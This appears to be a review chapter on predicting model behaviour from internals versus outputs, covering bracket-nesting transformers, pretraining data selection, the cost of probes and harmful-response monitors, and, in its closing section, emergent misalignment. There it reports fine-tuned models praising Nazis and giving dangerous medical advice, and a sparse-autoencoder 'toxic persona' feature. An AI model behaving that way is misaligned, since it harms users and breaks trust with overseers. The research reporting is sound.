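- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions if it doesn't. In "())))(", which ends at −2, it favours the last four brackets. In "())(((", which ends at 2, it favours every bracket except the third.

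Of the models with hierarchical heads on in-distribution data, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, 8% had both and 2% had neither.

A head that separates brackets by depth has no obvious use in a model that only counts brackets. We can therefore reasonably guess that a model with such a head follows the nesting rule, even before testing it on unfamiliar strings.

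### How well the heads predict the rule

The guess was mostly right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. The others may check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues had shown is possible.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and applied them to the other 120. They also held out all 30 models that shared a depth and weight decay, and fitted the predictors on the rest. The table gives the AUC for telling nesting models from the others. The second predictor uses five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, and no information about depth.

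| Predictor | Random models held out | Whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When random models were held out, the training settings alone predicted which rule a model would follow better than any measurement of attention did. Part of the hierarchical heads' apparent success as a predictor must also come from the one-layer models, which have no such heads and never learn nesting, so the number of layers is enough to classify them.

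The second column is more informative because it compares models of the same depth. In that comparison, the training settings were almost useless for predicting the rule. This is unsurprising because the held-out models differed only in seed and number of heads per layer, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule. Attention still helped, but with an AUC of 0.73, a hierarchical head is far from a reliable sign of which rule an individual model will follow.

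The general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so a good prediction didn't require understanding what the heads do. The heads' advantage is that they come with a reason to expect nesting, whereas researchers can make predictions from the general statistics only after fitting them to models whose rules they already know.

### Flattening the attention

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models depended on these attention patterns. In each model, they made every head attend equally to all the tokens available to it and measured the out-of-distribution score again. If depth-tracking heads implement the nesting rule, this should make nesting models reject fewer strings.

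That happened in models with violation-detecting heads. In models with sign-matching heads, flattening the attention raised the score, meaning the models followed the nesting rule more closely. Yet both types of head were about equally correlated with nesting across the population. Flattening one head at a time gave similar but weaker results, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

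Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. The definition of the heads makes a malfunction plausible. Every out-of-distribution string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from the violations, which are the only evidence that the string is badly nested. Uniform attention restores the violations' equal share. On familiar strings the head does no harm, because a string with a violation also has unequal numbers of brackets, and the model can reject it on that basis.

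The surprising result depends on how the heads are sorted. Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings, but the predictions use their behaviour on familiar ones. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% became violation-detecting on the out-of-distribution strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to lower the out-of-distribution score for both types. The heads used for prediction were therefore more closely related to the models' behaviour than the main result suggests.

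Flattening all the attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.5% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because the in-distribution effects were so small. Li and colleagues think that models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that the lack of an effect on familiar data is only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. This applies to most interventions on language models, because researchers usually test them on ordinary inputs.

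### English questions

The second experiment used the sentences about unicorns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, had already observed outputs to find out which training data leads a model to move the main auxiliary. They trained their models to copy statements as well as form questions. None of the 50 seeds learned to move the main auxiliary when no copied statement had a clause interrupting the main one ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), but most did when all the copied statements had such a clause.

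Li and colleagues trained 79 models of about 19 million parameters each, using the same procedure and varying essentially only the random seed. They looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the model wrote the question, gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such heads in 59 models. Of these models, 76% favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the models that favoured it had at least one such head.

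By these percentages, about 45 of the 59 models with the head favoured the main auxiliary, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Since 53 of the 79 models favoured it, always guessing "main auxiliary" would have been right 67% of the time. The head gives some information about which rule a model favours, with an AUC of 0.76, but much less than one might infer from the 76% and 85%.

There is also less reason to expect this head to predict the rule than in the bracket experiment. The main auxiliary is also the first one in every familiar sentence, so a head that attends to it is as useful in a model that moves the first auxiliary as in one that moves the main auxiliary. The correlation may be real, but nobody could have known its direction without testing some of the models on unfamiliar sentences.

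Flattening these heads changed the out-of-distribution score by less than one percentage point on average and left in-distribution accuracy at 100%. As with brackets, the heads predicted a rule that didn't seem to depend on them, but this time removing them didn't strengthen the rule. Li and colleagues describe the bracket result as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

The models may also not have settled on one rule. Qin and colleagues found that some runs stabilised at 0% or 100% while others kept swinging between the two rules, even though in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect throughout. Li and colleagues scored each model at one checkpoint, after 300,000 training steps, so a later checkpoint could have given a different answer if some of their runs were still swinging.

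### Prediction without a cause

Most research on models' internals aims to find mechanisms that researchers can intervene on. Li and colleagues argue that being able to predict a model's behaviour also demonstrates understanding, even if the prediction uses a feature that causes nothing. They compare their approach to twin studies in genetics, which are valuable although they rely on correlations. They also compare it to instrumentalism, the view that scientific concepts must make good predictions but don't have to describe real things.

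Predicting which rule a model will follow and explaining why it follows that rule are separate aims. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and it is reliable because the link between air pressure and storms holds in many places. But the reading also drops when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, so they have to know why it dropped to tell whether a storm is likely. A correlation between attention heads and a rule could likewise hold in one population of models and fail in another.

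Sharpness measures how much a model's loss rises when its parameters change slightly, and many researchers expected models with low sharpness to do better on new data. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between sharpness and test error among small image classifiers whose training images had been altered in the same ways. When they pooled all the classifiers, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. Among 50 language classifiers that differed only in seed, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness often reflected the learning rate instead, and a higher learning rate helps in some kinds of training and hurts in others.

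Measurements of outputs have the same problem. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) studied tendencies such as recognising objects by shape rather than texture, which earlier researchers had linked to better performance on unusual images. Across 48 image classifiers with the same architecture, many of these links disappeared. Some differed or even reversed in models trained on images designed to fool them.

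An average can hide such failures. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) predicted the rate of unsafe answers on one topic from the rate on another, for models left out of the fit. The median R² was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and for flattery it was 0.94. But for one model and pair of topics it was −6.81, far worse than always guessing that model's average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that a measure should give reasonable predictions across all the settings under study, not just on average. By that standard, the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for hierarchical heads matters more than the 0.85.

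Knowing what causes a model's behavior may make predictions about it more robust. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers used interventions to find the part of the representation that the model uses for an intermediate step, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They copied this part from a new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as the intermediate step implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

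When Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign in the prompts with another currency's sign, the AUC of the causal method fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. The AUC of an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.955 to 0.627. The causal method was the best on 8 of 10 tests with altered prompts. The researchers conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour.

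This suggests that causal evidence is useful even to someone who only wants predictions. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because predicting one model's answers is a different problem from predicting which rule each of many models has learned. But Huang and colleagues needed to know at least part of how the model solves each task. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where they knew little about the mechanism, their method had no clear advantage over the model's own confidence on familiar prompts.

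Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, combined a causal measure with a population of larger models. For each category of image, they extracted the network of components that produces the prediction, then scored how similar these networks were across styles such as photographs and sketches. Across 48 image classifiers, this similarity score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures of similarity between representations. They prove that the score will rank models correctly given enough styles, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they checked only on the models they tested. Those models also differed in architecture and training method, and the bracket experiment shows how much such settings can predict by themselves.

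Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a reason for even researchers looking for causes to make predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men. A neuron that responds to them could represent "doctor" or "male", and familiar sentences can't show which. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so testing the model on one would help decide between them. Lee and colleagues judge that attention fails all three of their standards, including predictiveness. The bracket models are at least a partial exception.

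### The population comes first

Li and colleagues' 270 bracket models needed little computing to train because the largest had only 153,000 parameters. Training them and some recurrent networks for comparison took about 25 hours of computing on H100 graphics cards. Training 270 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each would take over five years, at the earlier estimate of seven days per model. Using sets of already released models or fine-tuning copies of one model could reduce the computing needed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuned text classifiers fell into clusters according to whether the loss stayed low along the straight line between two models' parameters. On a sentence-inference task, models in one cluster ignored word order on unfamiliar inputs, while those in another relied on simple patterns of syntax.

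The researchers also knew both rules in advance and could write strings to separate them. Nobody has a complete list of the rules a large language model might have learned. If researchers can write inputs that separate two rules, they will usually learn more from running the model on those inputs than from examining its attention heads, and running it takes very little effort. Predictions from internals would be most useful for inputs that nobody has thought of, but researchers have no test results on those inputs to check that the correlation still holds.

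## Choosing pretraining data, and what the experiments cost

The 270 bracket models were tiny and their training data was artificial. Developers of language models make the same kind of comparison on real text when they decide which web pages to discard from a pretraining corpus, how strictly to remove duplicates, and how much code or academic writing to mix in. Measuring a finished model's internals is little help because they are choosing data for models that nobody has trained yet, so they rely almost entirely on observing outputs. They train a small model on each candidate corpus and assume that the corpus behind the best small model would also give the best large one. Each of these small training runs is called a proxy run.

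This assumption is hard to check. A developer usually trains only one large model, on the corpus it chose, and never finds out how the other corpora would have done. Comparing released models doesn't solve this, since they differ in architecture and training settings as well as in data.

### Twenty-five corpora

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained the larger models on the losing corpora too. They compared 25 corpora built from well-known text collections such as C4, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM. Some were the collections as published. Others left out part of a collection (Dolma without code, or without Reddit), kept only the 10% or 20% of pages that a quality filter ranked highest, or mixed DCLM and Dolma in various proportions.

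They trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, ranging from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was assigned 100 training tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on about 100 billion tokens. They used three seeds for each combination of corpus and size, for a total of 1,050 models. They completed all the runs with 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third seeds after a quarter of the planned compute.

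The test was whether small models pick the same winner as large ones. For each pair of corpora, the right choice is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, averaged over the three seeds. Then

decision accuracy = (pairs in which the small models favour the right choice) / (all pairs)

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is nearly the same measure as Kendall's τ, the rank agreement that Jain and Wallace used for attention weights. Without ties, τ is twice the decision accuracy minus 1.

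Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the correct choice in about 80% of pairs. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size, and each of these runs takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the compute was multiplied by the same factor. It made little difference whether that compute went into a small model trained to the end or a bigger one stopped early.

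An accuracy of 80% still means about 60 wrong choices. Many of these may be near-ties, where the chosen corpus is almost as good as the other, but decision accuracy counts all errors equally, regardless of the size of the gap. Decision accuracy is also different from the probability of finding the best corpus, which has to beat 24 others.

Some of the "right" choices must be luck as well. On most question sets, scores at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points for some corpora. With that much variation, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging over ten question sets should reduce this, but the remaining variation would probably keep any prediction method from reaching 100% accuracy.

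How well small models predict the ranking depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they could predict it with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the compute was close to that of the target runs. Magnusson and colleagues explain much of this by comparing how widely scores differ between corpora with how much they differ between seeds. A test is useful for choosing data when the differences between corpora are large relative to those between seeds.

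### Extrapolation and answer probabilities

Researchers can't predict from a ranking at one model size that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, but in principle they could by fitting a curve across sizes. For each corpus, Magnusson and colleagues fitted a curve relating loss to compute, of the same form that Chen and colleagues used for models with and without a vision encoder.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy and picked the corpus with the highest predicted score at the target size. None of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute, even though the corpora's curves often crossed. Each prediction needs runs at three or more sizes, which leaves less compute for the largest and most informative run, and errors in the fit probably cancel much of the benefit.

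Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the right answer helped more. Accuracy only records whether the right answer had the highest probability, and a very small model may get nearly everything wrong whichever corpus it was trained on. The probability it gives to the right answer can still differ between corpora. With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues used 0.01% of the target compute to predict the ranking with over 80% accuracy on several tests, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and two sets of programming problems.

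That is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, training would take just over a minute, about as long as fine-tuning a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. For this one purpose, training a variant can take almost as little compute as making a measurement.

On two sets of mathematics problems, though, predictions stayed near chance whether they used accuracy or the probability of the right answer. As the proxies approached the target size, accuracy became a better predictor than the probability of the right answer, which sometimes predicted less well than it had with smaller proxies.

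### The same settings for every corpus

Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size to the size of the model, but not to the corpus. This can mislead, because a variant may look bad only because the settings suit another variant better, as the tests of region modelling in image-text models showed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, make the same objection to nearly all research on choosing data. In a company, the people who train the final model tune its settings to whatever corpus they receive. The best corpus is therefore the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning, and a proxy run with fixed settings doesn't measure that loss.

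Wang and colleagues show that a ranking of datasets made with fixed training settings can reverse when the learning rate changes slightly. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text, using two similar learning rates that are both ordinary choices. DCLM gave a better loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate. Other settings, such as batch size and weight decay, affected the rankings less.

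A single training step gives the intuition. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training corpus, g_val the gradient on the validation text used for scoring, H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and η the learning rate. One step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that also reduces loss on the validation text. The second is a penalty for curvature, because the loss may start to rise again before a long step ends. Suppose corpus A has g_val · g = 1.0 and gᵀHg = 10, while corpus B has 0.9 and 4.

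| Learning rate | Change in loss, corpus A | Change in loss, corpus B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0088 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0400 | B |

The order flips at a rate of about 0.033. Curvature depends on the model as well as the corpus, so there is little reason to expect a ranking that depends on the second term to carry over to a larger model.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first term dominates. This makes the proxies worse models, but they are only used to compare corpora. The experiments supported both assumptions behind this approach. For a given model, the ranking of corpora at a tiny learning rate closely matched the ranking after full tuning, and small and large models trained at tiny rates gave almost identical rankings. The researchers also prove a version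 of the result for random feature models, a simple kind of network. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two corpora will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network, though the proof does not cover real transformers.

The main test used 23 corpora, with three families of small model as proxies and separately tuned runs of GPT2-Large as the target. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 for all three families at rates under 0.0001.

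The two papers' results are closer than they seem. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.92 means about 88%. Magnusson and colleagues' "strong baseline" of 80% is therefore about as accurate as Wang and colleagues' unreliable proxies. The targets differ, however, because only Wang and colleagues tuned the large models for each corpus.

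They also measured how much a wrong choice of corpus raises the final loss, which decision accuracy leaves out. If the proxies were trained at standard learning rates and a developer tried only their few top-ranked corpora at full size, the final loss could be more than 0.25 above the best available, which means a perplexity at least 28% higher.

One weakness is that the first term favors corpora similar to the validation text. That text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and 10 of the 23 corpora were different mixtures of the Pile. Part of the proxies' success may have come from detecting which corpora most resembled the Pile. This can't explain all of their success, because the method also improved rankings on five question-answering benchmarks. Still, a developer who wants a model to be good at something unlike the validation text should be cautious about relying on the method.

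A tiny learning rate also makes the proxy run similar to an internal measurement. Other researchers already select data by computing g_val · g directly, without training a model on each corpus. Wang and colleagues still train the variants and compare their losses, but those losses mostly reflect a quantity that one could estimate from gradients.

Neither study used models with more than 1 billion parameters. Testing whether a ranking holds for a model a hundred times larger would require training several such models, each on a different corpus, and tuning them all would multiply the compute again. Wang and colleagues needed more than 20,000 training runs to evaluate a method meant to save compute, even with models this small.

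### What a variant costs in practice

DataDecide's pretraining experiments took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics cards. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, they would cost about $1.6 million. Misra and Mahowald's grammar models took about 2,400 hours.

The figure is far above the estimate from the 6ND rule. The 75 largest models needed about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs each, or under 15,000 hours in total at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even if all 1,050 models had been the largest size and trained to the end, the total would have been about 204,000 hours. Graphics cards rarely sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second in real training, small models use them especially inefficiently, and testing more than 30,000 checkpoints also takes time. Times calculated from the rule, including the one minute for the proxy run above, are therefore best read as lower limits.

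A developer who only wants to choose a corpus needs much less. If all models train on the same number of tokens per parameter, training one 150-million-parameter proxy on each of 25 corpora takes roughly half the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run, or about 0.6% of the compute for a final 10-billion-parameter model. Three seeds per corpus would triple these figures, and tuning each proxy would multiply them again.

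Comparing outputs can be expensive even without any training. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the system asks three commercial models for up to 29 candidate solutions, then has GPT-5.2 read all the candidates together in three separate calls and choose. The system scored 76.1% on 120 public puzzles at $19.69 per puzzle, so one complete run costs about $2,400, and testing ten changes this way would cost about $24,000.

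With 120 puzzles, a score of 76% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small improvements would be hard to detect without running each version several times.

Saving intermediate results makes some comparisons much cheaper. Land found that the final selection step solved seven more test grids than a majority vote, and it accounted for only 13% of the cost. Running a majority vote on saved candidates costs almost nothing. Land also suspects that the order of the candidates in the prompt may bias the selection, and suggests shuffling them as a future improvement. Testing that on saved candidates would require repeating only the selection step, for about $300.

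### What a measurement costs in practice

Computation is usually the smaller part of a probe's expense. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect wrong steps in a language model's reasoning. Their probes are transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters, which is large for a probe. They trained one version on the model's representations at all layers and another on its attention weights and output scores.

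The version using representations took about 4 hours on a GH200 graphics card, and the version using attention took about 32. The attention version is slower because researchers have to read the attention weights, and fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the complete table of weights in memory. They process the weights in small blocks and discard them immediately, so researchers have to switch to slower code that writes the table out.

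The table also grows with the square of the text's length. In the small transformer with 12 layers and 144 heads, a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 9 million numbers in the layers' representations and 72 million attention weights. With 10,000 tokens, the figures are 92 million and 7.2 billion. Ni and colleagues kept only the weights on the five preceding tokens, but the slower code still had to compute the rest. The extra hours did not improve accuracy in the main test, where probes on Qwen3-8B's representations detected wrong steps better on average than probes using attention.

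A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, marked each step of the 32,000 worked solutions in the training set as right or wrong. Ni and colleagues put the cost of this labelling at about $200 per model in one place and over $2,000 in another. Even the lower figure is probably several times the price of four GPU-hours. They also had Qwen3-8B mark its own solutions with access to the correct answers, and probes trained on these labels did at least as well on average. If that holds elsewhere, much of the labelling expense is avoidable.

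Once trained, a probe can take very little computation to run. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with separate language models that read a conversation and flag harmful responses. The table gives the computation for a conversation of T tokens, where d is the length of each vector (5,120 in the model they probed, Qwen2.5-32B) and N is the number of parameters in the separate model.

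| Monitor | Formula | FLOPs per average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2d | 1.0 × 10⁴ |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | Td + 2d | 2.3 × 10⁶ |
| Probe on every token, highest 16-token average | 2Td + 2T | 4.5 × 10⁶ |
| Probe with learned attention over tokens | 4Td + 5T | 9.1 × 10⁶ |
| Separate model with 4 billion parameters | 2NT | 3.4 × 10¹² |

The separate model needs about 760,000 times as much computation as the probe that uses 16-token averages, but it was somewhat more accurate, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.971.

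The formulas count only the probe's own arithmetic, which is enough if the probed model has just written the response and its vectors are still available. If researchers have only the text, or the response came from a different model, they must first run the whole conversation through Qwen2.5-32B. By the 2NT rule, that takes about 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs, eight times as much as the separate monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that the probes were less accurate on other models' responses.

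Their probes used 20,000 labelled responses for training and another 10,000 for validation and testing. The labels came from an existing public collection, so no new labelling was needed. Labels can be reused this way when they describe the text, such as whether a response is harmful or which word is a verb, because they are valid for any model.

Labels that describe the model itself don't transfer to other models. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. To get labels, they first asked the model about a name in a Wikipedia passage without showing it the passage. If it answered correctly, they removed the name from the passage, so that a correct completion had to come from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in. The three models they studied had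 memorized different facts, so each needed its own set of 24,000 to 27,000 examples.

The probe never transfers directly to another model either, because that model's vectors have different meanings. Brink and colleagues add that retraining a model often means refitting its probe, and generating new examples if the model's knowledge has changed. This matters for the combined approach Belinkov favours, which is to train several variants and probe each one. Refitting a syntax probe for 25 variants takes little more than computing time, because the labelled sentences stay the same. Labelling the reasoning of 25 variants from scratch would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 at Ni and colleagues' two prices.

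### Public suites and access

Most groups can't afford to train hundreds of models, but they can use suites that others have released. So far, these suites have offered either many corpora or large models, but not both. Pythia, the first to offer a controlled comparison of corpora, covers only two, with runs of up to 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Later suites covered six, and DataDecide covers 25, but its largest runs used only about a thirtieth as much compute as Pythia's largest.

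With a public suite, comparing variants can take as little computation as measuring a model's internals. Running the 75 largest DataDecide models on a new test of a million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or two and a half minutes at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A developer with a new corpus could train one model of 150 million parameters by the published recipe in about four hours at that speed and compare it with 25 existing models of the same size. Researchers who want a better way to predict winners may not need to train anything, because Magnusson and colleagues also released the models' scores.

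Researchers can use a suite to study only the differences its makers built in. DataDecide can show how removing Reddit pages from Dolma affects a model, but finding out whether training on "a few days" leads a model to accept "a beautiful five days" requires a new filter and new training runs.

Researchers' options also depend on what a developer has released. They need only a model's weights, the file of trained parameters, to measure its internals, patch its activations or fine-tune copies of it. To retrain the model with one change, they also need the original training data, the full recipe (including the settings and the order of the data) and the computing power to repeat the run. For Llama and Qwen, only the weights are public out of the weights, data and full recipe. Anyone can probe these models, but an outsider could not remove a particular source of text from Qwen's training data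 and retrain it to learn what that source contributed.

Partial releases restrict researchers in less obvious ways. DCLM chose its filters by comparing many small models, then released the final corpus and a model trained on it, but not the small models. Other researchers can use what was released, but they can't check how close the rejected filters came without repeating the runs.

Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the training data of a commercial model available only through a paid interface. Land could change the prompts, supply a puzzle as text or as a picture, and compare the answers. These comparisons can show which form of input works better, but outsiders can't then probe the model or train it on different data.

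## Why does narrow fine-tuning make a model broadly misaligned?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests with replies that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, gave the effect its name. Definitions vary, but a misaligned answer is roughly one that shows an intent to harm or control people, or that encourages illegal or unethical acts.

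Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, from the model's outputs. Other researchers then measured such models' internals to explain it, and have tested their explanations on many new variants because these take very little compute to train.

### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, but most of these experiments use a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original parameters fixed. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix W, the fine-tuned one multiplies by

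W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows, and training changes only B and A. If the model's vectors have 5,120 numbers, a square W has about 26 million entries. An adapter of rank r = 32 has 327,680 entries for that matrix, and one of rank 1 has 10,240.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest setting that still shows the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team found it in models with as few as 500 million parameters, and when fine-tuning with only a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

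In one experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 230,447 tokens per run. By the 6ND rule, each run takes at most 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 20 seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Training an adapter takes only about two-thirds as much computation, because the backward pass can skip the derivatives for the fixed parameters. Pretraining the same model on 100 tokens per parameter, as in DataDecide, would take about six million times as much computation as the full fine-tuning run, or nearly four years at the same speed.

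### What the control variants rule out

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on coding answers isn't enough to cause the effect. The other had the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version also seemed fine, so the insecure code isn't enough by itself either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code.

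They also compared their models with jailbroken ones, trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models behaved differently and gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so a lost tendency to refuse doesn't explain the effect. Wang and colleagues support this with a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of bad answers in a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on incorrect answers.

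The educational control now looks weaker. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note that the question was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With the same note, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. Stating an educational purpose in the training data therefore seems to limit when GPT-4.1 gives misaligned answers, without fully preventing them. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

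Nadaf didn't reproduce the original contrast in Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

### How common the effect is

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original study found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

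Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model separately on insecure and secure code, with two seeds, and had another model rate 720 sentence completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure variant scored.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Statistically significant |
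|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
| Seven others, 4 to 120 billion | – | – | Neither |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models consistently show the effect. They would have found it in two models if they had used only the first seed, and in five if they had used only the second. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. The 40% rate at 14 billion parameters is consistent with these results because Turner and colleagues used bad medical, financial and sports advice, which has a stronger effect than insecure code.

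The broad misalignment also appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. In the seven runs with a significant effect, the model had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint without one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps. These checkpoints may still have a small effect, but stopping early avoids much of the harm.

### Finding a toxic persona in GPT-4o

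Comparing variants shows which training data causes the effect. To find out what changes inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. In a common version, it computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b) and then ĥ = Df + c

where h is the model's representation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of f are zero. Each entry is called a latent, and its column in D gives a direction d in the model's representation space. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

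Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's pretraining text. They then narrowed down the latents:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o and through nine variants trained on obviously bad answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered GPT-4o with each, which means adding a multiple of d to every token's vector at that layer.
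3. They kept the 10 latents that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

The strongest latent responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play prompts that try to bypass a model's rules. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned variants made them behave better. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

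One explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the model's features for characters who would give such answers, because this reduces the loss. These characters also behave badly in other situations, so the model's misbehaviour spreads beyond the training topic.

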